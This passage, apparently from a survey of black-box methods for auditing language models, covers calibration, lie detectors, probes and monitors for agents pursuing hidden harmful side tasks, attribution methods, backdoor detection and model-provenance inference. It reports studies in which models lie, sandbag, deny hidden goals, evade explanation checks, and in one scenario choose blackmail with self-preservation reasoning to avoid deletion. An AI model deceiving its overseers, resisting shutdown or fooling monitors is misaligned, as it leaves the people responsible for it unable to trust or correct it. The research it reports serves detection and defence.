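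| Signal | Answers sampled | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other sciences | AUROC, humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

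The combined score with two samples beat either signal alone with eight. One likely reason is that two answers can only agree or disagree, so self-consistency sorts the questions into just two classes, and the stated confidence figures then rank the questions within each class. Using fewer samples matters because these models reason at length for each one.

Users should not take a model's stated confidence literally. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that it depends on how the prompt asks for it, and that prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence. An analyst can check stated confidence by asking the model a few hundred questions with known answers and counting how often it is right when it states 90%. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy is called the expected calibration error.

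*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated while stating the same confidence for every answer. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% has a calibration error of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust.

### When every sample repeats the mistake

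If one model always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia and another always answers Canberra, ten samples from either model form a single group with zero entropy. Entropy and self-consistency depend only on the sizes of the groups, so they cannot distinguish the two models, even with more samples. Farquhar made the same point to the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

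Models often repeat the same wrong answer on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. One of their two tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. On that test, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. In a smaller test on 48 of the questions, 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys. Newer models will answer more of the questions correctly, but agreement will be no better at revealing the errors they repeat.

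Checking an answer with a second company's model helps less than one might hope. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed 14 of the questions, and on ten of these they chose the same wrong option, about twice as many as expected by chance. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions, so anyone measuring self-consistency on multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options between samples.

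Agreement among sampled answers is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding could have stopped once the early answers agreed, using 60% fewer samples without increasing the error rate.

### Asking unrelated questions after a suspected lie

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) define a lie as a wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly under an ordinary prompt. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. Asking GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?" never produced an admission, so they looked for indirect signs.

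Their detector adds a yes-or-no question after the suspect answer, records the reply, returns the conversation to the suspect answer, and asks the next question. It does this 48 times. Some questions are about lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?", and some are about simple facts. Others have no sensible answer, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" A logistic regression then turns the pattern of replies into a probability:

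P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + Σ_*i* *w_i* *x_i*))

Here *x_i* is 1 if the model answered "yes" to question *i* and 0 if it answered "no". Pacchiardi and colleagues fitted the weights *w_i* and the constant *b* to about 1,800 true and false answers from GPT-3.5. Anyone using the detector can therefore test a statement without knowing whether it is true.

In 2023, the detector achieved an AUROC above 0.99 on new topics and also worked on several models it had not been fitted to. The AUROC fell to 0.76 in role-plays that gave the model a motive to lie, such as selling a dog of an unhealthy breed. When the model went along with a user's mistaken suggestion, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, but using log-probabilities instead of yes-or-no replies raised it to 0.74.

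The detector seems to pick up a disposition to lie in the next few replies rather than the lie itself. It gave false alarms when the model had been instructed to lie but had not yet done so, and it missed lies when the model was later instructed to be truthful from then on.

### Newer models and activation probes

Three years later, the method looked much weaker in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute. The study compared a version that used 50 questions and log-probabilities with two activation probes. One probe was trained on true and false statements, and the other on activations from the moment the model answers a question like "did you lie in the last message?" The comparison covered 31 open models prompted to lie and 13 that the researchers had trained to lie. One of the trained models used feminine forms for the user when translating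 into French but denied knowing the user's gender.

The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly identified, so guessing scores 0.5. The median score was lower for trained lies than for prompted lies, falling from 0.85 to 0.50 for the unrelated questions, from 0.85 to 0.52 for the first probe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the second. A judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave that judge an advantage. API customers also usually cannot see the reasoning.

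Badly placed thresholds explain part of the drop. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary answers. On the trained lies, the first probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer 75% of the time, so a better threshold would have helped. The unrelated-questions method had an AUROC of only 0.62, so a better threshold would have helped it little.

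Black-box methods that didn't rely on unrelated questions did much better in a lie-detection competition in July 2026. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, reports that the organisers' baselines had average AUROCs, across three families of open models, of 0.567 for asking unrelated questions, 0.565 to 0.644 for three kinds of probe, and 0.758 for a judge that read the conversation. EleutherAI's own black-box entry scored 0.926. In it, a small trusted model answered the user's question without seeing the suspect reply, rewrote that reply as a list of claims, and then judged twice whether the reply was honest, with the order of the options reversed the second time. Adding information from inside the suspect model raised the score only to 0.945. A rival team overtook both entries on the last day.

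Much of that success came from judges using their own knowledge to estimate what the suspect model knew. To show this, EleutherAI built 120 conversations in which the suspect gave the same reply, that it did not know the answer. In half of them the reply was false, because the suspect had answered the question correctly all five times in earlier tests. Three judges separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question itself predicted which denials were false better than the judges did, with an AUROC of about 0.82, and once EleutherAI allowed for this, no detectable signal remained. A judge's own knowledge helps with trivia, but not with facts that only the suspect has, such as the contents of its system prompt.

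Detectors can learn other shortcuts. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings of answers to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The classifiers caught 89% of cases when the deceptive and honest answers came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model. They had learned to recognise the model that wrote each answer. The fingerprints used in API audits also depend on models being recognisable from their answers.

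Training on more kinds of lie does not necessarily solve this. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report their own lies. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no extra training. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when asked "did you lie?"

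The best recent results for probes come from the nonprofit FAR.AI. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts and used them to detect agents secretly pursuing a harmful side task. In one set of tests, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider at a strict threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, where one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of a large Qwen model's harmful steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3 did. The researchers could not fairly compare the probes with monitors built on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, because those models' APIs blocked too many of the requests.

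They also tested eight models trained to deny a hidden goal. Because the same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another, they conclude that black-box monitors fail here by design. That is true of monitors that only read transcripts, but an analyst who can query the model can ask a follow-up question. One of their own baselines followed the denial with a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and took the log-probability of the reply that admitted the lie minus that of the reply that stood by the denial. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. On the sabotage tests, though, the best probes caught more than this baseline did.

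For this kind of lie, token probabilities were as informative as activations. Text alone is a poor substitute for those probabilities. If a model admits the lie with a probability of 0.1%, an analyst needs about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one admission, and many more to compare two such small probabilities. The baseline also requires an immediate reply, so it cannot be used on models whose reasoning customers cannot switch off.

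### Costs and thresholds

| Method | Queries for each answer checked | Labelled examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10, plus 18 to 90 implication checks | Questions with known answers, to set a threshold |
| Stated confidence with self-consistency | 2 or more | Questions with known answers, to convert scores into probabilities |
| Unrelated questions | 48 to 50 short ones | Lies and honest answers, to fit the classifier and set a threshold |
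| Judge, EleutherAI | 4 to the judge, none to the suspect | Lies and honest answers, to set a threshold |
| Follow-up question with log-probabilities | 1 or 2 | Lies and honest answers, to set a threshold |
| Activation probe | None, but requires the weights | Lies and honest answers, often thousands, to train the probe and set a threshold |

Labelled lies are much harder to collect than questions with known answers, because someone has to establish what the model would have said without the pressure to lie. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 recheck their labels, about a quarter changed. Some apparent lies were random changes of answer, and a model playing a character may not be lying in any useful sense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that researchers cannot yet evaluate a detector of strategic deception, because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive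 or honest.

Small mistakes in setting a threshold can also change the results greatly. Cooney and colleagues found such a mistake in the released code for an earlier probe. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73% of lies.

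## Explaining one output by changing the input

A model may give the same answer every time and still base it on something irrelevant, such as the name of the person in the question. To find out which parts of an input affect an answer, an analyst can change them and query the model again. Researchers call this attribution, and the black-box methods for it follow the same procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts, such as words, sentences or patches of an image.
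2. Remove or alter some of the parts.
3. Query the model again and measure how the output changes.
4. Assign each part a share of the change.

The methods differ mainly in which combinations of parts they try and how they divide the change.

### Dividing the change between the parts

Suppose an analyst asks a model whether a patient needs to see a doctor today. The prompt can mention a fever, a stiff neck, both or neither. The probability of "yes" is 0.2 with neither symptom, 0.5 with only the fever, 0.3 with only the stiff neck, and 0.9 with both. The two symptoms together raise the probability by 0.7.

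**Occlusion** removes one part of the full input at a time. Removing the fever lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, so the fever scores 0.6. Removing only the stiff neck lowers it to 0.5, so the stiff neck scores 0.4. These scores add up to 1.0, more than the 0.7 that the two symptoms add together. The fever alone adds 0.3 and the stiff neck alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both are present, and occlusion counts it twice because it includes it in both scores.

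**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The analyst starts with neither part, adds the parts in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. The fever adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The stiff neck adds 0.1 or 0.4, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to exactly 0.7. For *M* parts, the value of part *i* is

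φ_*i* = Σ_*S* [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *v*(*S*) is the output when the input contains only the parts in the set *S*, and the sum covers every set that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that, among methods that explain an output by adding up one score for each part of the input, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must account for the whole output, an absent part must score zero, and a part's score must not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination of parts. But a reader who sees only the fever's score of 0.45 cannot tell that its effect doubles when the patient also has a stiff neck.

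**LIME** fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many variants of the input with random parts missing and record the model's output for each. They then choose the formula *g*, a weighted sum of the parts present, that minimises

Σ_*z* π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where π(*z*) = e^(−D(*x*, *z*)²/σ²)

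Here *f*(*z*) is the model's output on the variant *z*, and D(*x*, *z*) is the distance between that variant and the original input *x*. Variants close to the original count most, and σ sets how quickly influence falls with distance. Limiting the number of parts in the formula keeps it readable.

The choice of π affects the result. If the full prompt in the example has weight 1, each prompt with one symptom 0.5 and the prompt with neither 0.1, the best-fitting formula gives the fever 0.54 and the stiff neck 0.34. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME sets these weights by rule of thumb, and they derive weights for which the same kind of fit returns the Shapley values.

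| Method | Fever | Stiff neck | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Shapley values | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

All three methods rank the fever first, but they can disagree more seriously when one part of the input can substitute for another. Suppose either symptom alone raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and adding the second made no further difference. Removing one symptom would leave the probability at 0.9, so occlusion would give both a score of zero, while their Shapley values would be 0.4 each.

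Even rough scores can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of test posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts had the same pattern, so measuring accuracy on them could not reveal the problem.

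### Reducing the number of queries

Computing exact Shapley values requires querying the model on every combination of the input's parts. A prompt of 20 sentences has more than a million combinations, so analysts usually estimate the values from a random sample. LIME also needs many queries, and in 2016 it took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by a large image classifier.

*Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) introduces hierarchical perturbation (HiPe), which reduces the number of queries by ignoring image regions that seem not to matter. It produces a saliency map, which colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the output. HiPe first replaces large overlapping regions, one at a time, with their average colour and records how far the model's confidence falls. It keeps the regions that score above the midpoint between the lowest and highest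 scores, splits them into smaller ones and repeats the test. It stops when the regions reach a minimum size or none passes the threshold.

On one standard set of photographs, HiPe took 0.94 seconds per image, compared with about 26 seconds for RISE, which covers the image with thousands of random masks, and 53 seconds for Extremal Perturbation. The brightest point of HiPe's map fell on the right object in 54.6% of cases, compared with 55.6% and 55.7% for the slower methods. Cooper and colleagues point out that this benchmark is imperfect, because a model may recognise a fridge partly from the microwave beside it, and a map that correctly showed this could lose points.

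The same idea could work for long prompts. To find one decisive word in a 1,000-word document, an analyst could remove each 100-word passage in turn, then each ten-word piece of the passage that matters, then each word of the piece that matters. That takes 30 altered prompts instead of 1,000.

HiPe saves computation by assuming that an important region has a visible effect when changed by itself. Because it changes one region at a time, it can miss two distant regions that matter mainly in combination. If a contract states the same deadline on pages 2 and 40, removing either page may change nothing, and the search will then discard both.

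### Unnatural inputs and local explanations

Removing part of an input can produce something the model would never normally receive. Deleting a verb, for example, usually leaves an ungrammatical sentence. If the model's answer changes because of the broken grammar, the analyst may wrongly conclude that the verb's meaning mattered. Replacing the missing part can also create unrealistic inputs. Many Shapley estimates draw each missing value independently from other records, which could produce a record of a six-year-old who has smoked for thirty years.

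The choice of replacement matters more in some cases than in others. Cooper and colleagues tried filling regions with the local average colour, a blur or a uniform colour, and their benchmark score changed by only about one percentage point. The results of editing written reasoning, discussed below, depend much more on the replacement. An analyst can try several replacements and rely only on effects that appear with all of them.

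How the analyst divides the input also limits what the explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of important patches can explain because the tone covers the whole picture. They suggest measuring how well the fitted formula predicts the model's outputs on the variants, and reporting the result with the explanation.

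An explanation can also hold for some inputs and not for others, as with the spam filter that ignored wording only in messages from known addresses. An image classifier might recognise dolphins by the water around them when there is water, and by their shape when there is none. An analyst who explained only photographs taken at sea would wrongly predict that the classifier will miss a dolphin on a beach. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that even a LIME explanation of a single prediction is uncertain, partly because LIME draws its variants at random, so a second run may give different weights.

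### Why some saliency maps failed

Saliency maps have a poor reputation among many AI researchers, largely because of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting from the layer nearest the output. A map that explains what a classifier has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced, but maps from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using any trained model.

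Both methods are white-box, because they need the network's gradients. Guided BackProp also sets negative gradients to zero as it works backwards through the network. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis suggesting that this procedure partly reconstructs the original picture. Two other gradient methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the tests. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that some of the failures may have come from the tasks used in the tests rather than from the methods.

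Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and HiPe are much less prone to this failure. They compute their scores from the model's outputs, so a scrambled model with different outputs will generally get different scores. Cooper and colleagues also checked that HiPe's maps depend on the output being explained. Given a handwritten zero, HiPe highlighted the whole digit for the output "zero" and only the upper curve for the output "nine".

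A map that passes such tests can still be wrong, because it can depend on the model and still miss an interaction. A more direct check is to remove the highest-scoring parts of the input first and measure how quickly the output falls. But this check favours black-box methods, because they alter the input in much the same way.

### When the answer varies between samples

The methods above were designed for models that return a number. For a language model, the analyst in the patient example would have to estimate each probability from repeated answers. With 100 answers to each of the four prompts, the difference of 0.20 between the two Shapley values would have a standard error of about 0.07.

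Open-ended answers have no single probability to track. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore compare whole sets of answers, in a method called Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA):

1. Sample many answers to the original prompt.
2. Replace one token with a near neighbour, meaning a token with a similar embedding, and sample many answers to the changed prompt.
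3. Convert all the answers into embeddings and compute the energy distance between the two sets, with a p-value.
4. Repeat with other neighbours of the same token, and average the distances and the p-values.
5. Do the same for every token, and shade the prompt according to the results.

In one example, a model gives legal advice that depends on the person's name, which should be irrelevant. An auditor could investigate further without having suspected the name beforehand.

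DBSA tests something slightly different from occlusion. Replacing "California" with "Nevada" in a contract tests whether the choice of state matters, while deleting the word tests whether naming a state matters at all. Near neighbours can also differ greatly in meaning, since words such as "increase" and "decrease" appear in similar contexts and often have similar embeddings. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that reliable neighbours are hard to find.

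The p-values also need careful interpretation. In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect. Rauba and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model is stable, but it could equally mean that the test had too little power. Averaging the p-values can also hide an effect. If one neighbour clearly changes the answers (p = 0.001) and another does not (p = 0.6), the average is about 0.3.

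Rauba and colleagues also compared word rankings across seven models and found little agreement. The correlation between the rankings for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, where 1 would mean they were identical. They conclude that the models differ in what they respond to. That is plausible, but nobody has correct rankings to compare with, so the experiment cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

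A full analysis of a 200-token prompt, with three neighbours per token and 50 answers per neighbour, requires 30,000 answers and costs about $600 at two cents each. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids most of this sampling by keeping one response fixed and reading the log-probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. The analyst must be able to run a chosen response through the model and get those log-probabilities back, which the leading APIs do not allow.

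### Resampling a chain of reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, each sentence becomes part of the input for the next. An analyst can therefore treat the reasoning as something to perturb. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the importance of a sentence as follows:

1. Cut the reasoning off just before the sentence and have the model continue 100 times, each time to a final answer.
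2. Keep the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original sentence.
3. Cut the reasoning off just after the original sentence and generate another 100 continuations.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

They compare the answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance = Σ_*a* P(*a* | different sentence) × ln[P(*a* | different sentence) / P(*a* | original sentence)]

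Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 90% of the time after the original sentence and 50% of the time after a different sentence. The importance of the original sentence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero if the sentence made no difference.

One problem in the study asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four to get 20, which is wrong because the first 6 needs only three binary digits (110). In its thirteenth sentence it started to convert the number to decimal instead, which led to the correct answer, 19. The resampled answers were much more accurate from that sentence on. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, did not show that this sentence was important, because the model had not yet done the conversion when it was interrupted.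 Across 20 reasoning traces, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than calculations.

A model may also return to an idea after the analyst removes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore count how many times they must resample before an idea stops returning, and measure its effect using only continuations in which it never reappears. They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a company plans to delete an AI system, and the system has evidence that the executive in charge is having an affair. Four open models sometimes chose blackmail, and their reasoning included sentences about self-preservation. These sentences were the easiest to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

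This is evidence against taking the models' stated motive at face value. Macar and colleagues do not conclude that self-preservation played no part, since it might affect the model's internal calculations without appearing in the text. Their filter may also distort the comparison, because continuations that never mention an idea may differ in other ways, such as length.

The same experiments showed that unnatural edits can mislead. When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. The effects were much larger when they resampled until the model produced such a sentence itself, and some kinds of sentence eliminated blackmail altogether. An analyst who had tried only handwritten edits might have concluded that the reasoning had little influence on the decision.

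Sometimes no single sentence in a model's reasoning is responsible for its answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening sentences of that reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual.

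Reading a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for resampling it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar sentences in which a model wonders whether it has made a mistake in a geometry problem. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged each step's importance from the text alone did far worse than measurement noise would explain. Du and colleagues also found that testing every step separately produces many false positives when a trace has hundreds of steps, so they looked for lasting shifts across the whole sequence.

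Limiting the length of continuations can create another kind of false positive. If each continuation may use only 1,024 tokens, the success rate will jump once the remaining work fits within that limit, even if the latest sentence contributed nothing. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, compared continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Of 178 combinations of a problem and a small model, only one still showed a point at which the earlier reasoning gave an advantage that more computation could not replace. Analysts can mostly avoid this error by letting every continuation run to its end, although that requires more computation.

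Resampling already takes a lot of computation. The traces of Bogdan and colleagues averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence would produce about 14,400 per trace. The analyst must also be able to read the reasoning, cut it off at any point and have the model continue. These experiments therefore used open-weight models, as did *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), which inserted hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models. The providers of Claude, Gemini and GPT-6 withhold the raw reasoning, so a customer can only resample from a coarser point, such as an earlier turn in a conversation.

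### Testing the reasons a model gives

Asking a model why it gave an answer takes one query. But the reply is another output, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that it may justify the answer without identifying its cause. An analyst can treat the stated reasons as a hypothesis and test them by changing the input.

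*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) does this for text classifiers with backdoors, which make them give a label chosen by an attacker when the input contains a trigger. The test that needs the least computation asks the classifier for a label and a short summary of its reasons, then measures how well the summary's words match the input. If the attacker has trained the classifier to change only the label, the match is usually poor. Across 40 combinations of two language models, five datasets and four kinds of attack, the test's AUROC for separating inputs with the trigger from clean ones was at least 0.94 in all but one. In that one it was 0.75, and half the attacks went undetected.

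In a stronger test, the analyst asks the classifier to quote the passages that support its label, then submits the quotations alone and, separately, the text without them. If the quotations alone produce a different label, or the remaining text produces the same one, the label may not have been based on the quoted passages. This can also happen when nothing is wrong, since a report on a football match is still about sport after two sentences are removed. Liu and Zou therefore set the threshold using inputs known to be clean.

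Liu and Zou also trained classifiers to give the attacker's label together with a convincing explanation. At a threshold that flagged 10% of clean inputs, 69% to 92% of these attacks passed the summary test, depending on the kind of attack. Adding the quotation test reduced this to 46% to 63%. They call explanations "useful traces, not certificates". One weakness is that the compromised classifier judges its own evidence. A separate model could judge it instead, but that would show only whether the quoted passages justify the label, not whether the trigger produced it.

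## Inferring how a model was built

An auditor may want to know which texts a developer trained a model on, whether it runs with hidden instructions, or how large it is. The auditor cannot settle these questions from the model's responses alone, because models built in different ways can have the same response distributions. The auditor also needs either a collection of other models with known histories or an assumption about how the model works inside.

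### Comparing a model with a labelled collection

Suppose an auditor suspects that a company fine-tuned its model on confidential medical records. An auditor who has 50 models with such training and 50 without it can put the same questions to all of them and see which group the suspect resembles. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, developed this idea into a procedure:

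1. Send the same *m* queries to the suspect and to every model in the collection.
2. Convert the answers into embeddings, and average them if a model answered the same query several times.
3. Compute the distance between every pair of models.
4. Use multidimensional scaling to give each model a few coordinates, so that the distances between the points match the computed distances as closely as possible.
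5. Train a classifier on the coordinates of the labelled models, meaning those with known histories, and apply it to the suspect.

The "data kernel perspective space" is their name for the map that the fourth step produces. The distance between models *i* and *k* is

D_*ik* = (1/*m*) √(Σ_*j* ‖x̄_*ij* − x̄_*kj*‖²)

where x̄_*ij* is the average embedding of model *i*'s answers to query *j*. If two models' answers are 0.3 apart on one query and 0.4 apart on another, the distance between the models is ½ × √(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.25.

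Without the fourth step, the classifier would have too many inputs and too few examples to learn from. With 100 queries and embeddings of 768 numbers, each model is initially represented by 76,800 numbers, and the auditor may have only a hundred models. Multidimensional scaling can reduce this to about eight numbers per model.

The map can also predict quantities. In one experiment, the researchers estimated the toxicity of each of 58 open models by taking the toxicity score of its nearest neighbour on the map. With enough queries, this was more accurate than averaging the scores of the model's relatives, such as the model it was fine-tuned from. The auditor also does not have to grade the new model's answers.

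Averaging the embeddings discards some information. A model that always gives moderate advice could have nearly the same average as one that alternates between two extremes. Helm and colleagues (2026) account for this by comparing whole sets of answers, for example with the energy distance.

The map's accuracy also depends on how many answers are sampled from each model. In *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how far the estimated positions stray from the true ones. The error vanishes as more models are added if the number of answers per query grows faster than the square of the number of models. Collecting that many answers would be expensive, but an auditor may need fewer in practice, since the 2024 experiments used one answer per query.

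### Finding the informative queries

Questions about politics are the best way to detect training on political text, but an auditor often won't know which questions will be informative. The 2026 paper's discriminative factorization is a way to describe the difference between good and bad queries, and to estimate it from the models' answers. It writes the squared distance between two models' response distributions, for a query *q*, as a sum over *r* directions in which models can differ:

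d²(*q*; *f*, *f*′) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ(*q*) × φ_ℓ(*f*, *f*′)

Here φ_ℓ measures how much the models *f* and *f*′ differ along direction ℓ, and α_ℓ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the query brings out that difference. Suppose two models differ only in their attitude to natural remedies, with φ = 0.5. If "What should I take for a headache?" has weight α = 0.8, the squared distance between the models' answers is 0.4. "What is the square root of 144?" has weight α = 0, so the models give the same answer.

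If a random query has zero weight along a given direction with probability ρ, the chance that *m* queries miss at least one of *r* directions is at most *r*ρ^*m*. If the auditor tolerates a total failure probability of δ, and reserves half of it for the risk of having too few labelled models, the number of queries needed is

*m* = ln(δ/2*r*) / ln(ρ), rounded up.

With δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.7, the auditor needs 11 queries for one direction and 15 for five. If 99% of queries missed the only direction that mattered, the auditor would need 368.

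The first two budgets look small partly because the guarantee is only that some classifier will do better than guessing, which could mean being right 51% of the time. A stronger version guarantees an error rate close to the best possible, but it requires an embedding that never maps two different answers to the same point.

Both versions also assume enough labelled models, and more queries cannot make up for having too few. When Helm and colleagues added queries in tests on simulated models, the failure rate fell, then levelled off at a value that depended on the number of labelled models. In the hardest case, the correct label depended on ten yes-or-no traits, which can combine in 1,024 ways. With 100 labelled models, the classifier failed to beat guessing about half the time, however many queries it had.

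An auditor does not know *r* or ρ in advance, but can estimate them from a table with one row per query and one column per pair of models. Each entry is the squared distance between that pair's answers to that query. A singular value decomposition breaks the table into simple patterns and gives each a strength, called its singular value. The number of strong patterns is an estimate of *r*, and the patterns also give each query a weight. The auditor then separates the queries with weights near zero from the rest.

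### Three tests on real models

The first test was the experiment described at the start, in which the classifier had to detect whether a small Qwen model's fine-tuning data included questions about politics. The share of political questions ranged from 10% to 100% of the 500 training examples.

For the second test, on hidden instructions, the researchers wrote 100 system prompts, each describing an adviser with a different speciality and audience. Half included an instruction to prefer "time-tested, natural approaches", and the other half included an instruction to judge each option on its merits. The informative queries were requests for recommendations, such as what to consider when choosing a multivitamin, and avoided words like "organic" that might prompt the bias.

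The third used 120 chatbots for a fictional company. Sixty could search only public documents. The others could also search restricted files on finance, personnel, or both. The public documents included some material on finance and jobs to make the test harder, since every chatbot could then say something on those subjects.

The table gives the errors of one type of classifier when the researchers supplied informative queries themselves and trained it on 70% of the models.

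| Property to detect | Error with 1 query | With 10 queries | With 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions in the fine-tuning data | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| Biased system prompt | 39% | 25% | 4% |
| Access to restricted documents | 17% | 1% | Under 1% |

The researchers' estimates of which queries were informative agreed only weakly with their own choices. The adjusted Rand index (1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance) was between 0.15 and 0.18, which corresponds to sorting about 70% of the queries correctly. With a different embedding model, the sorting for the system-prompt test was no better than chance. Still, in all three main experiments, the queries estimated to be informative led to fewer errors than a random mix. In the document test, ten of them brought the error close to zero, while twenty estimated to be uninformative left it above 10%.

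The table of distances does not include the labels, so the estimate favours queries on which the models differ most, whatever the reason. That worked here because the researchers had built each collection around the property they wanted to detect. In a collection of unrelated commercial models, the largest differences might come from writing style, and the auditor could end up with queries that detect style instead of the intended property.

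The main obstacle is getting the collection. Nobody outside Anthropic has a hundred versions of Claude with known differences in their training data. Hidden instructions are easier to study, because a customer can write a hundred system prompts for the same model and label them. The auditor still has to guess roughly what the hidden instruction might be, and the classifier may fail if the real instruction works differently from the guesses.

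### Recovering a model's hidden width

The other approach needs no collection, because it relies on how language models compute their outputs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used it to recover the exact hidden width of several of OpenAI's models. The hidden width is the number of activations that a model uses to represent its input just before it chooses the next token.

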